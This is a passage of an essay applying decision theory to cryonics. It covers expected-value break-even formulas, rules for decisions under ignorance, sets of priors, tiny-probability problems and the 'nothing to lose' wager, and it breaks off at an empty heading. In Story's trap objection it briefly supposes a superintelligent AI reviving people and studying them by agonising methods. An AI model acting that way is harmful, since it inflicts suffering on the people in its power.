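# Assuming a good or a bad future when deciding about speculative technology

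## The decision and the assumptions it needs

Cryonics is the practice of preserving the body or brain of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that later technology will revive them. It is the standard example of a speculative technology, meaning one that is unproven or does not yet exist, and whose benefits would come mostly in the future. People considering cryonics have to decide, while they are alive and able to pay, whether to buy a chance of revival in a society that nobody can describe. The decision depends partly on whether cryonics will work and partly on what the future will be like, because even a technically perfect revival could leave the person in a life worse than no life at all.

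The procedure begins after a doctor has declared death. A team replaces much of the water in the tissues with cryoprotectants, chemicals that hinder ice from forming, then cools the body or the head and stores it in liquid nitrogen. No one has yet revived a preserved person. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports that several hundred people are in storage and thousands more have signed up. (Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, a preservation organisation.) *Cryonics* (2024), by the philosopher Daniel Story, puts the price at $80,000 or more, which customers usually fund through life insurance. A cheaper variant uses chemicals to lock the brain's proteins in place; Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists it at $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body.

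### Technical and non-technical assumptions

Technical assumptions concern whether the technology will work. One is that long-term memories are stored in the lasting structure of the brain, so a brain with no activity still holds them. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so rather few respondents gave an answer near the median.

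Another technical assumption is that cooling and storage leave that structure in good enough condition, and the evidence for this has improved. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) took slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the brains of adult mice, cooled them in liquid nitrogen to an ice-free glass, and kept them cold for up to a week. After rewarming, the slices again showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning, though some responses were weaker than in fresh tissue. In Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* (2026), German called the work "a proof of principle" and not a demonstration with a whole organism. Phelan (2026), in *Scientists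 Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*, reported that researchers at the University of Minnesota had revived whole pig kidneys after a year at −150 °C. Kidneys don't store memories, and the nearest evidence on memory comes from a roundworm. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, trained worms still remembered what they had learned after being cryopreserved and revived. Nobody has independently replicated that experiment, and the worm has only about 300 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain.

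A third assumption is that the laws of physics allow the machines needed for revival. Repairing a preserved brain may require molecular assemblers, hypothetical devices that would build and mend tissue molecule by molecule. Story notes that scientists dispute whether such devices are possible.

Non-technical assumptions concern society, motives, personal identity and the worth of the resulting life. An organisation has to stay solvent and honest for the decades or centuries that the body must be kept cold. The physician Steven Harris reports that Cryonic Interment, a Californian company, collapsed through poor management in the mid-1970s and lost at least a dozen of the people in its care (Harris (1989), in *Will Cryonics Work?*). Someone in the future also has to want to revive the dead. *Cryonics Chances*, an undated mailing-list message, describes a poll in which the median respondent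 saw an 81% chance that a civilisation able to revive them would choose not to, though the message's writer thought this far too gloomy. The life that follows also has to be worth living.

That last assumption is easy to leave out. Harris drew up thirteen conditions for cryonics to work and multiplied their probabilities. R. Michael Perry, who wrote an appendix to the article, classed seven of the thirteen as social rather than technical, in a passage quoted in *What is the probability of cryonics working?* These include war, law, the fate of the cryonics organisation and the price of revival. None of the thirteen concerns the quality of life after revival. Harris counts cryonics as a success if an ageless being exists who has access to at least half of the dead person's memories and who feels, at least at first, like the same person. Cryonics would meet that definition even if the revived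 person were a prisoner under permanent interrogation.

### Expected value, utility and conditional probability

The usual way to combine such assumptions is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $100. Since money is a poor measure of some outcomes, decision theorists prefer to use utility, a number representing how good an outcome is for the person deciding.

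A utility scale needs a zero, and death is a convenient one here. An outcome above zero is then better for the person than staying dead, and an outcome below zero is worse. The blogger niplav tacitly does the same in dollars by valuing an ordinary death at $0 (niplav, in *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*). Outcomes below zero are possible. Story points out that all the major philosophical views of why death is bad, including Epicurus's, allow that a life can become so bad that death is no worse than continuing to live.

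The calculation uses two kinds of probability. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. A cryonics buyer needs to estimate the probability that the future is bad given that revival happens, rather than the overall probability of a bad future, because in a bad future that revives nobody, the buyer stays dead, which the calculation values at zero.

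niplav argues that this number is much lower than the prior. Civilisational collapse, nuclear war and stable totalitarianism would all tend to stop anyone from developing revival technology, and for most malicious actors it would be easier to create new people than to restore old ones. Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 possible futures are bad, and that good futures revive the buyer one time in ten but bad ones only one time in a hundred. That makes 60 revivals into good futures and 4 into bad ones. The prior chance of a bad future was 40%; the chance given revival is 4 in 64, or about 6%.

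All of that reduction comes from the guess that bad societies revive people a tenth as often as good ones. If they revived people equally often, the chance would stay at 40%, and it would rise if cruel societies had some special use for the preserved. niplav judges such exceptions very unlikely, including a future in which beings indifferent to humans revive the dead to question them about the past. Nobody has data on any of this. The direction of niplav's argument seems right for most of the disasters people fear, but the argument does not apply to futures in which someone revives people for bad reasons.

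### Good for whom

In these calculations, a "bad" future is one that is bad for the person deciding. The relevant quality is the future's friendliness, meaning how well a future society would treat the people living in it, including anyone the technology has revived or kept alive. A future can be good overall and still unfriendly to a small group. Story imagines a virtual world that prohibits suicide for sound paternalistic reasons. The rule benefits ordinary residents, but a revived person, who would probably be very unlike them, might find life there unbearable and have no way out. Conversely, a society that gives most of its members miserable lives might treat a few visitors from the past as honoured curiosities.

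The two standards differ most on human extinction. For a person already in storage, extinction has the same utility as never waking up, which is zero. Its overall value depends on the ethical theory. niplav observes that most people who work on preventing extinction regard an empty world as a gigantic loss, while anti-natalists, who hold that it is wrong or harmful to bring people into existence, regard it as good. People therefore mean different things by a "neutral" future, and two people can agree on every forecast but disagree about whether the future will be good.

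### The basic formula

For the cryonics buyer, the calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the probability of revival
- b, the chance that the future is bad for the buyer, given revival
- G, the utility of revival into a good future
- B, the disutility of revival into a bad one, written as a positive number
- C, the cost of the arrangement, in the same units

There are three outcomes. With probability 1 − p the buyer stays dead, which adds nothing. With probability p(1 − b) the buyer gains G, and with probability pb the buyer loses B. The buyer pays C in every case. Cryonics is therefore worth buying if

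p[(1 − b)G − bB] > C

Suppose, using the invented figures above, that 60 in every 1,000 futures contain a good revival and 4 contain a bad one, and that a good future is worth 100 units. If a bad future is worth −100 units, the expected value of preservation is 5.6 units, and the buyer should accept any cost below that. If a bad future is ten times worse, at −1,000 units, the expected value falls to 2. At −10,000 units, the expected value is −34, and the buyer should refuse preservation even if it is free.

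Somewhere between those cases lies a chance of a bad future at which accepting and declining have equal expected value. This is the break-even probability. With cost ignored, it is the value of b at which the bracket equals zero:

(1 − b)G = bB, so G = b(G + B), so b = G/(G + B)

If B equals G, the break-even probability is 50%, so the buyer should accept as long as a good future is more likely than a bad one. If B is ten times G, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. If B is a hundred times G, it is 1/101, or about 1%.

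This reasoning is partly circular. On the standard theory of utility, saying that a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good just means that the person would be indifferent between death and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of the good future and a 1/11 chance of the bad one. So people can't use the formula to work out how much to fear a bad future, but they can use it to check whether their fear, forecast and decision are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of a bad future at 5%, thinks such a future is a hundred times as bad as a good one is good, and signs up anyway is either mistaken about one of those numbers or not maximising expected value.

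Including the cost C lowers the threshold, so b must be below (G − C/p)/(G + B). In the running example p is 6.4%, so when B is ten times G, a cost of 1 unit reduces the break-even probability from about 9% to about 8%. If C is greater than pG, the purchase is not worth making, however good the future is. This is the familiar objection that cryonics is too unlikely to work to be worth the money, and it applies even if there is no chance of a bad future.

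The probability of revival, p, multiplies the whole bracket, so it scales the expected gain or loss. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends only on the friendliness of the future, represented by b, G and B. Better preservation therefore increases an expected loss as well as an expected gain. In the case with an expected value of −34, doubling the chance of revival brings it to −68. On these numbers, a pessimist about the future who reads that mouse brain tissue has recovered from −196 °C has a stronger reason to decline. Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics in the 1960s, avoided this problem by arguing that the frozen have nothing to lose, which amounts to leaving out the term bB.

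The separation is less clean in practice than in the algebra. Several non-technical assumptions, such as the survival of the cryonics organisation and the willingness of later people to revive anyone, belong in p along with the technical ones. The two probabilities can also change together. A technique that allowed revival in fifty years instead of three hundred would raise p, because there would be less time for something to go wrong, and would probably change b, because the buyer would wake in a society more like the present one. But no laboratory result bears directly on G or B, and evidence about b has to come from history, arguments about what future people will want, and the buyer's initial general expectation about the future.

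Two other decisions have a similar structure. People who try to prevent human extinction are trying to make a long future more likely, which is a gain only if that future would be good overall, counting everyone in it. People who decide when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have to weigh the lives its benefits might save against the risk that an early launch ends in catastrophe.

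## Rules for assuming the best, the worst or something between

People who say they are assuming a good future may believe the future will be good, or may only be leaving bad futures out of their plans for simplicity. People who assume the worst often think a bad future is unlikely but want to give it extra weight as a precaution. These assumptions need different justifications. Decision theorists have also devised rules for people who feel unable to assign any probabilities to possible futures.

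### Believing, simplifying and being cautious

A belief that the future will be good needs evidence, possibly a lot of it, and the comfort of the belief doesn't count. If a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, buying breaks even when the probability of the bad future is about 9%, so a buyer who is 90% sure of a good future should still decline.

A buyer can leave a possible future out of the decision without estimating its probability, but only if accepting and declining have the same utility in that future. Such a future adds nothing to the expected gain from accepting, however likely it is. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, made a version of this idea an axiom, the sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), if two options have the same outcomes outside some event, a person's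 preference between them should depend only on their outcomes inside it.

Buyers who care only about their own lives can therefore ignore futures in which humanity dies out before reviving anyone, except for the fee they will have paid. They can't ignore futures in which a cruel society revives them, because accepting then leaves them worse off than declining by the full disutility of the bad life. Someone who reasons "I would only wake up if things had gone well" may ignore the bad futures if cruel societies never revive anyone. That condition is a factual claim, stronger than the version niplav defends, and the sure-thing principle doesn't support it.

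Caution is an attitude to risk, and some decision theorists think it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a theory of this kind, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk-averse person keeps the same probabilities but gives more weight to the relatively bad outcomes of each option. People may report this extra weight as a forecast, saying "the future will probably be terrible" when they mean "I would rather be safe". It is also easy to count the same fear twice, because a buyer who valued a bad future at −1,000 by asking which gambles they would accept has probably already included their caution in that number.

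### Five rules on one table

Decision theorists call a choice without probabilities a decision under ignorance. Sinn (1980) traces the classic rules for such choices to the 1940s and 1950s: maximin to Abraham Wald, the weighting of best and worst to Leonid Hurwicz, and minimax regret to Jürg Niehans and Savage. Treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is a much older idea, usually named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

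The invented figures below give the buyer's utility in each case. The figures for the good and bad futures already include the cost of the arrangement, and the −1 is that cost when the technology fails.

| | Good future | Bad future | Technology fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules work as follows:

- Maximin: choose the option with the best worst outcome. Accepting can end at −1,000 and declining always ends at 0, so the buyer declines.
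- Maximax: choose the option with the best possible outcome. Accepting can bring 100 and declining can't, so the buyer accepts.
- Hurwicz's rule: score each option as α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the buyer's optimism. Accepting scores 100α − 1,000(1 − α), or 1,100α − 1,000. This is above zero only if α is more than 10/11, or about 0.91.
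- Equal probabilities, also known as the principle of indifference: give each column the same probability and maximise expected utility. Accepting scores (100 − 1,000 − 1)/3, or about −300, so the buyer declines.
- Minimax regret: for each column, work out how far each option falls short of the best option there, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Accepting falls short by 1,000 in a bad future. Declining falls short by 100 in a good one, so the buyer declines.

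If the bad future is worth −50 instead of −1,000, three of the verdicts change.

| Rule | Bad future at −1,000 | Bad future at −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Decline | Decline |
| Maximax | Accept | Accept |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Decline (score −450) | Accept (score 25) |
| Equal probabilities | Decline (about −300) | Accept (about 16) |
| Minimax regret | Decline (shortfall 1,000 against 100) | Accept (shortfall 50 against 100) |

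Under Hurwicz's rule the buyer now needs an α of only a third. This changes the decision for anyone whose α is between 0.33 and 0.91, which probably includes most people.

The agreement between the last three rows adds little support for their answer, because the three rules make nearly the same comparison. When there are only two options and one is always worth 0, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule with α at 0.5 both favor the other option only if the gain from its good outcome is larger than the loss from its bad one. Giving these three columns equal probabilities leads to the same comparison, except that it also subtracts the 1 unit lost if the technology fails.

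Maximin depends less on pessimism about the future than its reputation suggests. A buyer who follows maximin would decline the technology even if the table left out the bad future, because the technology might fail and the buyer would then lose 1 unit.

### Objections to the rules

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, gives an example against maximin. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag turns out to hold a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green, in which case the other must pay a penny. Someone who follows maximin has to refuse. A defender can reply that this isn't a case of ignorance, because everybody knows such tetrahedra are rare. On this view, maximin is meant for cases where the worst outcome is unbearable, the safe option is tolerable and nobody can say how likely anything is. Some people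 see cryonics this way. But this defence allows maximin only when the worst outcome isn't far-fetched, and deciding whether it is far-fetched takes a rough judgement of probability.

Maximin also ignores everything except the worst outcome. If two preservation contracts both risk −1,000 but one gives a better life in a good future, maximin ranks them as equal. One fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, and so on upwards. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* identifies the axioms that lead to this refined rule and to the corresponding refinement of maximax.

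Maximax has the opposite fault, since a buyer who follows it would accept even if the bad future were worth minus a billion. At best, it gives the right answer when there is nothing to lose. If the bad future were no worse than death and the arrangement were free, accepting would be at least as good as declining in every case, which is reason enough to accept without using maximax.

Hurwicz's rule leaves open how to choose α. The threshold of 10/11 is one minus the break-even probability of 1/11 from the basic formula, so in this table a buyer with an α of 0.95 acts like someone who is sure of revival, ignores the cost, and thinks a good future 95% likely. Hurwicz meant α to represent temperament, but it functions as a probability that needs no evidence to support it. A buyer can still use the rule in reverse, by computing how optimistic they would have to be to accept and then asking whether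 they have grounds for that much optimism.

The trouble with minimax regret is that an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Take the table with the bad future at −50, where the buyer accepts. Suppose a company now offers to alter its clients so that they flourish in a harsh society and are miserable in a kind one, with utilities of 100 in a bad future, −200 in a good one and −1 if the technology fails. The altered contract has a largest shortfall of 300, so the buyer rejects it. But its mere availability raises the largest shortfall of ordinary preservation from 50 to 150, while that of declining stays at 100, and so the buyer now declines. A defender can insist on counting only serious options, though someone then has to decide which options are serious. (The "regret" here is only a shortfall in utility. A person who declines and stays dead will not feel any.)

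### How to divide up the futures

If all the futures are given equal probabilities, the decision depends on how the buyer divides them up. When the bad future is worth −50, the average over three columns is about 16 and the buyer accepts. If the bad future is split into two columns, one for tyranny and one for captivity by a private owner, each worth −50, the average becomes (100 − 50 − 50 − 1)/4, which is just below zero, and the buyer declines. Splitting the good future has the opposite effect. Even with the bad future at −1,000, the buyer accepts if the good future is divided into eleven columns, each worth 100. A person who can imagine many kinds of disaster will therefore end up a pessimist under this rule, without having learned anything about the future.

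Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that this objection would count against every plausible rule. His proof starts with two possible states of the world and two options. Option x is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while option y is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Without probabilities there is no reason to prefer either, so they are equally good. Gustafsson then splits state 2 into two parts and adds a third option, z.

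| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state makes no difference, and adding z doesn't affect how x compares with y, then x and y are still equally good. Options y and z are also equally good, since z is y with the payoffs of state 1 and state 2b swapped. So x and z are equally good. But z is at least as good as x in every state and better in state 2a, so z must be better than x. We therefore have to give up one of the assumptions, and Gustafsson thinks the easiest to give up is that splitting a state makes no difference.

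This is a good defence against anyone who prefers another rule to equal probabilities but accepts the remaining assumptions. However, it leaves open how many kinds of bad future a cryonics buyer should count. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. On this proposal, outcomes count as the same only if reason requires indifference between them, and Gustafsson concedes that this would probably multiply the states enormously. Schwarz suspects that the advice would then be terrible. For example, someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, would have to bet that the next one isn't black, because there are more ways of being some other colour.

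Schwarz has more sympathy for a proposal, based on the philosopher Roger White's work, that two possibilities get equal probabilities only if the evidence is neutral between them. That seems right, but it means the buyer still has to look at the evidence and can't give good and bad futures equal probabilities just because there is a word for each.

### Sets of priors

Someone can know something about how likely an outcome is and still be too unsure to name a single probability. A cryonics buyer might think that the chance of a bad future, given revival, is between 2% and 20%, and feel that any more exact figure would be made up. A set of priors can represent this uncertainty by including every probability the buyer takes seriously.

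In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a formal foundation to a cautious rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility. The person calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose the buyer is confident that the chance of revival is 10%. In the original table, with the bad future at −1,000, accepting has an expected utility of 6.9 if the chance of a bad future is 2%, and −12.9 if it is 20%. The lowest figure is below zero, so the buyer declines. With the bad future at −50, even the 20% prior gives 6.1, so the buyer accepts.

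The rule is therefore much less extreme than maximin. With the bad future at −1,000, the buyer accepts as long as the chance of a bad future is below about 8% on every prior in the set. With the bad future at −50, the limit is about 61%. But the buyer declines, however likely a good future is, if the set includes a prior on which revival has less than about a 1% chance, because the likely loss of 1 unit then outweighs the unlikely gain of 100.

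The case for using sets of priors comes partly from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first is better only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red. Maxmin expected utility fits both because it ranks bets by their worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is a third for red and zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" and a third for "red or yellow".

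Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were following maxmin expected utility. The two distinctive axioms are that hedging between two equally good options never makes a person worse off, and that mixing both options with the same guaranteed outcome never reverses a preference between them. The rule gives up the sure-thing principle. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under that principle the yellow payoff shouldn't affect the choice, but the popular choices depend on it. A buyer who adopts the rule can't automatically ignore futures in which the choice makes no difference.

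Critics usually object that the rule is still too pessimistic, because a single gloomy prior can determine the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several less pessimistic versions. In one, the person averages the expected utility under their best estimate with the lowest expected utility, weighting the best estimate by their confidence in it. If the buyer's best estimate is a 5% chance of a bad future, accepting has an expected utility of 3.6 on that estimate and −12.9 on the worst prior. The buyer should then accept only if their confidence in the estimate is above about 78%.

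Another approach is to leave options unranked when different priors favour different ones. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the worst-case rule with a stricter standard, on which one option counts as better only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. With the bad future at −1,000, neither accepting nor declining passes this test. I think that is a more honest description of the buyer's position, but the buyer still has to accept or decline.

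### Tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes

Expected value sets no limit on how much an unlikely outcome can count. A 10% chance of a good life worth 100 units adds 10 to the total. A one-in-a-million chance of endless captivity at minus a billion units subtracts 1,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of a paradise worth a billion adds 1,000. If a buyer includes both, the decision depends on which is slightly more likely, and nobody can estimate either chance. Pascal's wager, to which critics sometimes compare cryonics, is the most famous argument of this kind. Its reward is infinite, but *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that similar problems arise when the values are merely very large.

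Beckstead and Thomas show how hard the problem is to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

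There are only three ways to respond to the devil. Reckless people take every swap, so they will give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Timid people at some point refuse a swap that makes the prize slightly less likely, however much larger the prize becomes. Everyone else has to give up transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third.

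The same problem arises with years of suffering, the version that matters to someone who fears revival. A reckless person in this sense would choose many years of certain suffering over a tiny chance of vastly more. They would also refuse cryonics, however well it worked, if they saw any chance of a sufficiently long captivity.

One proposal is to bound utility. If no future can be worse than −10,000, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst subtracts at most 0.01 from expected utility, too little to matter. Such a limit is fairly natural for good outcomes, since the billionth happy year may add little to a life. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical about bounding bad outcomes, because further years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad. A buyer who bounds only good outcomes builds in pessimism, since a bad enough outcome, however unlikely, will then outweigh every possible benefit.

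Bounds also have odd consequences in moral cases. If the value of the whole world has an upper limit, the importance of helping people now depends on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies, because helping can add only a little value to a world near the limit.

The other main proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat them as zero, whatever the outcome. Roko (2009), in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, applied a cutoff of this kind to cryonics. Roko imagined the best future available, asked how unlikely it could be and still be worth pursuing, and settled on roughly the chance of rolling four sixes in a row, or about one in a thousand. This rule at least treats hope and fear alike, because outcomes less likely than the cutoff are ignored however good or bad they are.

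Commenters on the post disagreed about the cutoff. One suggested that human probability estimates might stop being accurate enough to use below one in a thousand. Another replied that zero is an estimate too, and not obviously a better one. A third noted that people who work in health and safety routinely deal with risks of one in a million. The comments also included the algebraic point that refusing every gamble at odds of a thousand to one amounts to holding that no prize is worth more than a thousand times the stake, so for these gambles Roko's cutoff works like a bound on utility.

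Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that the results of using a cutoff also depend on how the futures are divided. A one-in-300 chance of captivity is above Roko's threshold, but if it is divided into ten equally likely kinds of captivity, each has a one-in-3,000 chance and all ten are ignored. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which the person ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. With the same threshold, the buyer would now ignore the worst two kinds of captivity and count the other eight. This solves the division problem, but Beckstead and Thomas think the result is still implausibly timid.

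Under Roko's cutoff, better technology can also give a cryonics buyer a reason to cancel. Suppose revival has a 10% chance, 0.5% of revivals lead to a terrible future, and such a future is worth −100,000. The overall chance of the terrible future is one in 2,000, so a buyer who uses the cutoff ignores it and signs up. If better technology then raises the chance of revival to 50%, the chance of the terrible future rises to one in 400, so the buyer has to count it and should cancel. Without a cutoff, the buyer would have declined from the start.

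Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that intuitions against it deserve little trust because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. But Wilkinson is defending fanaticism about moral value, and grants that one of Monton's arguments looks stronger when people are choosing for themselves. A person lives only once, and can't repeat a long-shot gamble often enough for the wins to make up for the losses. Across the world, many people's gambles might average out. If that is right, a person could reasonably ignore a remote chance when deciding whether to buy cryonics, but count one when deciding whether to fund work against human extinction.

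Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that the most general difficulties for people who resist tiny probabilities also apply to fanatics. Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), goes further and proposes to stop using formal theory for such cases. He argues that people can disregard its results below some level of probability, without expecting an exact boundary. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected in the comments that this doesn't escape the problem, since anyone disposed to answer all of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or inconsistent, with or without a formula. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit to an answer in advance. That is acceptable for the devil's offers, which will never come, but it helps less with cryonics, where a person has to sign or not sign.

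### Consistency and forecasts

The main theorems of expected utility theory concern consistency. If a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, including the sure-thing principle, then that person always maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The axioms place almost no restriction on those probabilities. If the chance of revival is 10% and a bad future is valued at −1,000, a buyer who puts the chance of a bad future at 2% should accept and one who puts it at 20% should decline. Both are consistent, but they may not both be reasonable.

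Formal theory can therefore show the 20% buyer that signing up would conflict with their own numbers, but it can't show that 20% is too high. To judge that, the buyer needs evidence about how future societies are likely to treat the people they revive.

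## The argument that cryonics has nothing to lose

If the oldest argument for cryonics is sound, the buyer doesn't need that evidence. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger compared being frozen with being buried. In a passage that Story quotes, he wrote that "with bad luck, the frozen people will simply remain dead," as they would if buried. With good luck, they will wake up and live for a very long time. Ettinger thought this prize so large that even a small chance of it was worth taking.

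This is a dominance argument. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Someone who has such an option doesn't need to know how likely the cases are, because no probabilities could make the other option better. Story cites the anthropologist Tiffany Romain, who found the argument widespread among cryonics supporters and called it the "why not?" approach.

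Ettinger did attach a condition. His book, which bheater quotes in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, starts from the fact that extreme cold can preserve a body and the assumption that medicine will eventually learn to repair the damage "if civilization endures". That condition is about whether a society capable of reviving the dead will exist, and it leaves open how such a society would treat them.

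The argument also leaves out the price. A buyer who never wakes up has lost the fee, so cryonics can weakly dominate burial only if it is free. Story lists other harms, including distress to mourners and, for some customers, the loss of the last part of their lives, because they choose to die early to limit the damage from disease before preservation. Advocates usually reply that these losses are trivial compared with the possible benefit, as a few dollars would be compared with a chance of winning trillions. They may be right, but that is a claim about expected value, so it depends on how likely the benefit is. Story sets these losses aside and argues that the buyer would have something to lose even if cryonics were free.

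### The cryonic wager

Pascal argued that although nobody can know whether God exists, people should bet that he does, because a believer gains everything if right and loses nothing if wrong. *Cryoethics* (Shaw, 2009) presents cryonics as a more persuasive version of this bet, in which revival replaces heaven, eternal oblivion replaces hell, and $80,000 replaces a life of religious observance. A buyer who is never revived has wasted some money but can't regret it, while one who is revived lives longer and might live forever, so Shaw calls the potential benefits "virtually infinite".

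Shaw is right that most of the standard objections to Pascal's wager fail against this version. People may be unable to make themselves believe in God, but a cryonics customer only has to sign a contract. God might refuse to reward anyone who believes for personal gain, but a customer's motives don't affect whether revival works. Shaw also thinks the odds are better, since the customer is only hoping for a few hundred years of scientific progress.

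One objection to Pascal's wager applies to cryonics better than Shaw allows. Critics of Pascal point out that there are many possible gods, and that some might punish the people who took the bet. Shaw dismisses this objection because people can buy cryonics whichever god they believe in. But the buyer faces many possible revivers, and some might harm the people they revive. Shaw's wager makes this risk hard to see because it replaces hell with oblivion, so the worst outcome is the death that everyone would have had anyway.

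Shaw mentions one way the buyer could lose, which is that preservation might keep them out of heaven if God exists. Shaw considers that risk worth taking. This is a sensible way to judge a gamble, but Ettinger's argument requires that there be no risk at all.

Richard Gibson assigns a score to each outcome of the wager in the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* (2022). Buying cryonics scores 1 if it works and −0.5 if it doesn't, for the wasted money. Declining scores −1 if cryonics works, for the missed chance, and 0 if it doesn't. Gibson adds each option's scores and gets 0.5 for buying and −1 for declining.

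Adding the scores like this treats success and failure as equally likely, which few people believe. The scores also include the same benefit twice, as a gain for the buyer and as a loss for the person who declines, even though that person stays dead whether or not cryonics would have worked. If death scores zero in both cases, buying is the better choice only when cryonics has more than a one-in-three chance of working. A larger benefit would lower that threshold, but the buyer would still need to know something about the odds.

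### Story's trap objection

Story objects that revival could leave the buyer in a trap situation, in which their life has permanently ceased to be worth living and they can't end it. Story thinks people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are often in such a situation today, and so are prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death.

A preserved person has almost no control over the conditions of their revival. Other people look after the body, possibly for centuries, and the organisation that accepted it may no longer have it when the person is revived. Story gives two examples of what could go wrong. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive the person, keep them alive and study them by agonising methods, without compunction. In the other, the person wakes up as an upload, a mind running on a computer, in a virtual world that a technology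 company owns and runs at 10,000 times normal speed. The person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company makes money from the residents and doesn't let them end their lives. It keeps the world going for 50 years, which the person experiences as 500,000.

Story calls these live possibilities because there is some evidence for them. Intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it is expedient, and a revived person would be a rare source of information about the past. Many respectable theories of mind allow for uploading, and companies already run virtual worlds that some people find tedious. Story ignores the possibility that everyone lives in a simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. Story also leaves out botched revivals in which the person suffers for a few minutes and dies, since these are about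 as bad as never waking up.

The table below compares free cryonics with burial.

| | Never revived | Revived into a good life | Revived into a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cryonics | 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Burial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last column, free cryonics weakly dominates burial. With that column included, it no longer does, because a dominant option must be at least as good in every case, and cryonics is worse in this one. This holds whether the chance of a trap is one in ten or one in a million. Ettinger could ignore probabilities only because he assumed that burial was never the better outcome.

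The objection still relies slightly on probability. The simulators who punish cryonics customers would logically defeat dominance too, since the buyer would lose. If every conceivable case counted, hardly any practical choice would dominate another. Story therefore has to separate realistic possibilities from far-fetched ones, which requires only a rough judgement of likelihood.

Defeating the dominance argument doesn't show that cryonics is a bad choice. In a shorter version of the objection from 2022, Story compared a bet that can't win or lose any money with one that has unspecified chances of winning and losing, and thought the first was arguably "the safer and better bet". It is safer, but whether it is better depends on the chances and the sums. The 2024 paper is more careful and allows that cryonics might be a good risky bet, if someone can show that traps are unlikely compared with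 good outcomes.

Like cryonics, resuscitating someone whose heart has stopped can turn out worse than letting them die, because a few survivors are left with severe brain damage, in a life they would not have wanted and can't end. Most people still want doctors to try, because they have some idea of how often resuscitation goes well, but cryonics customers have no such figures for revival.

### Who would revive people and mistreat them

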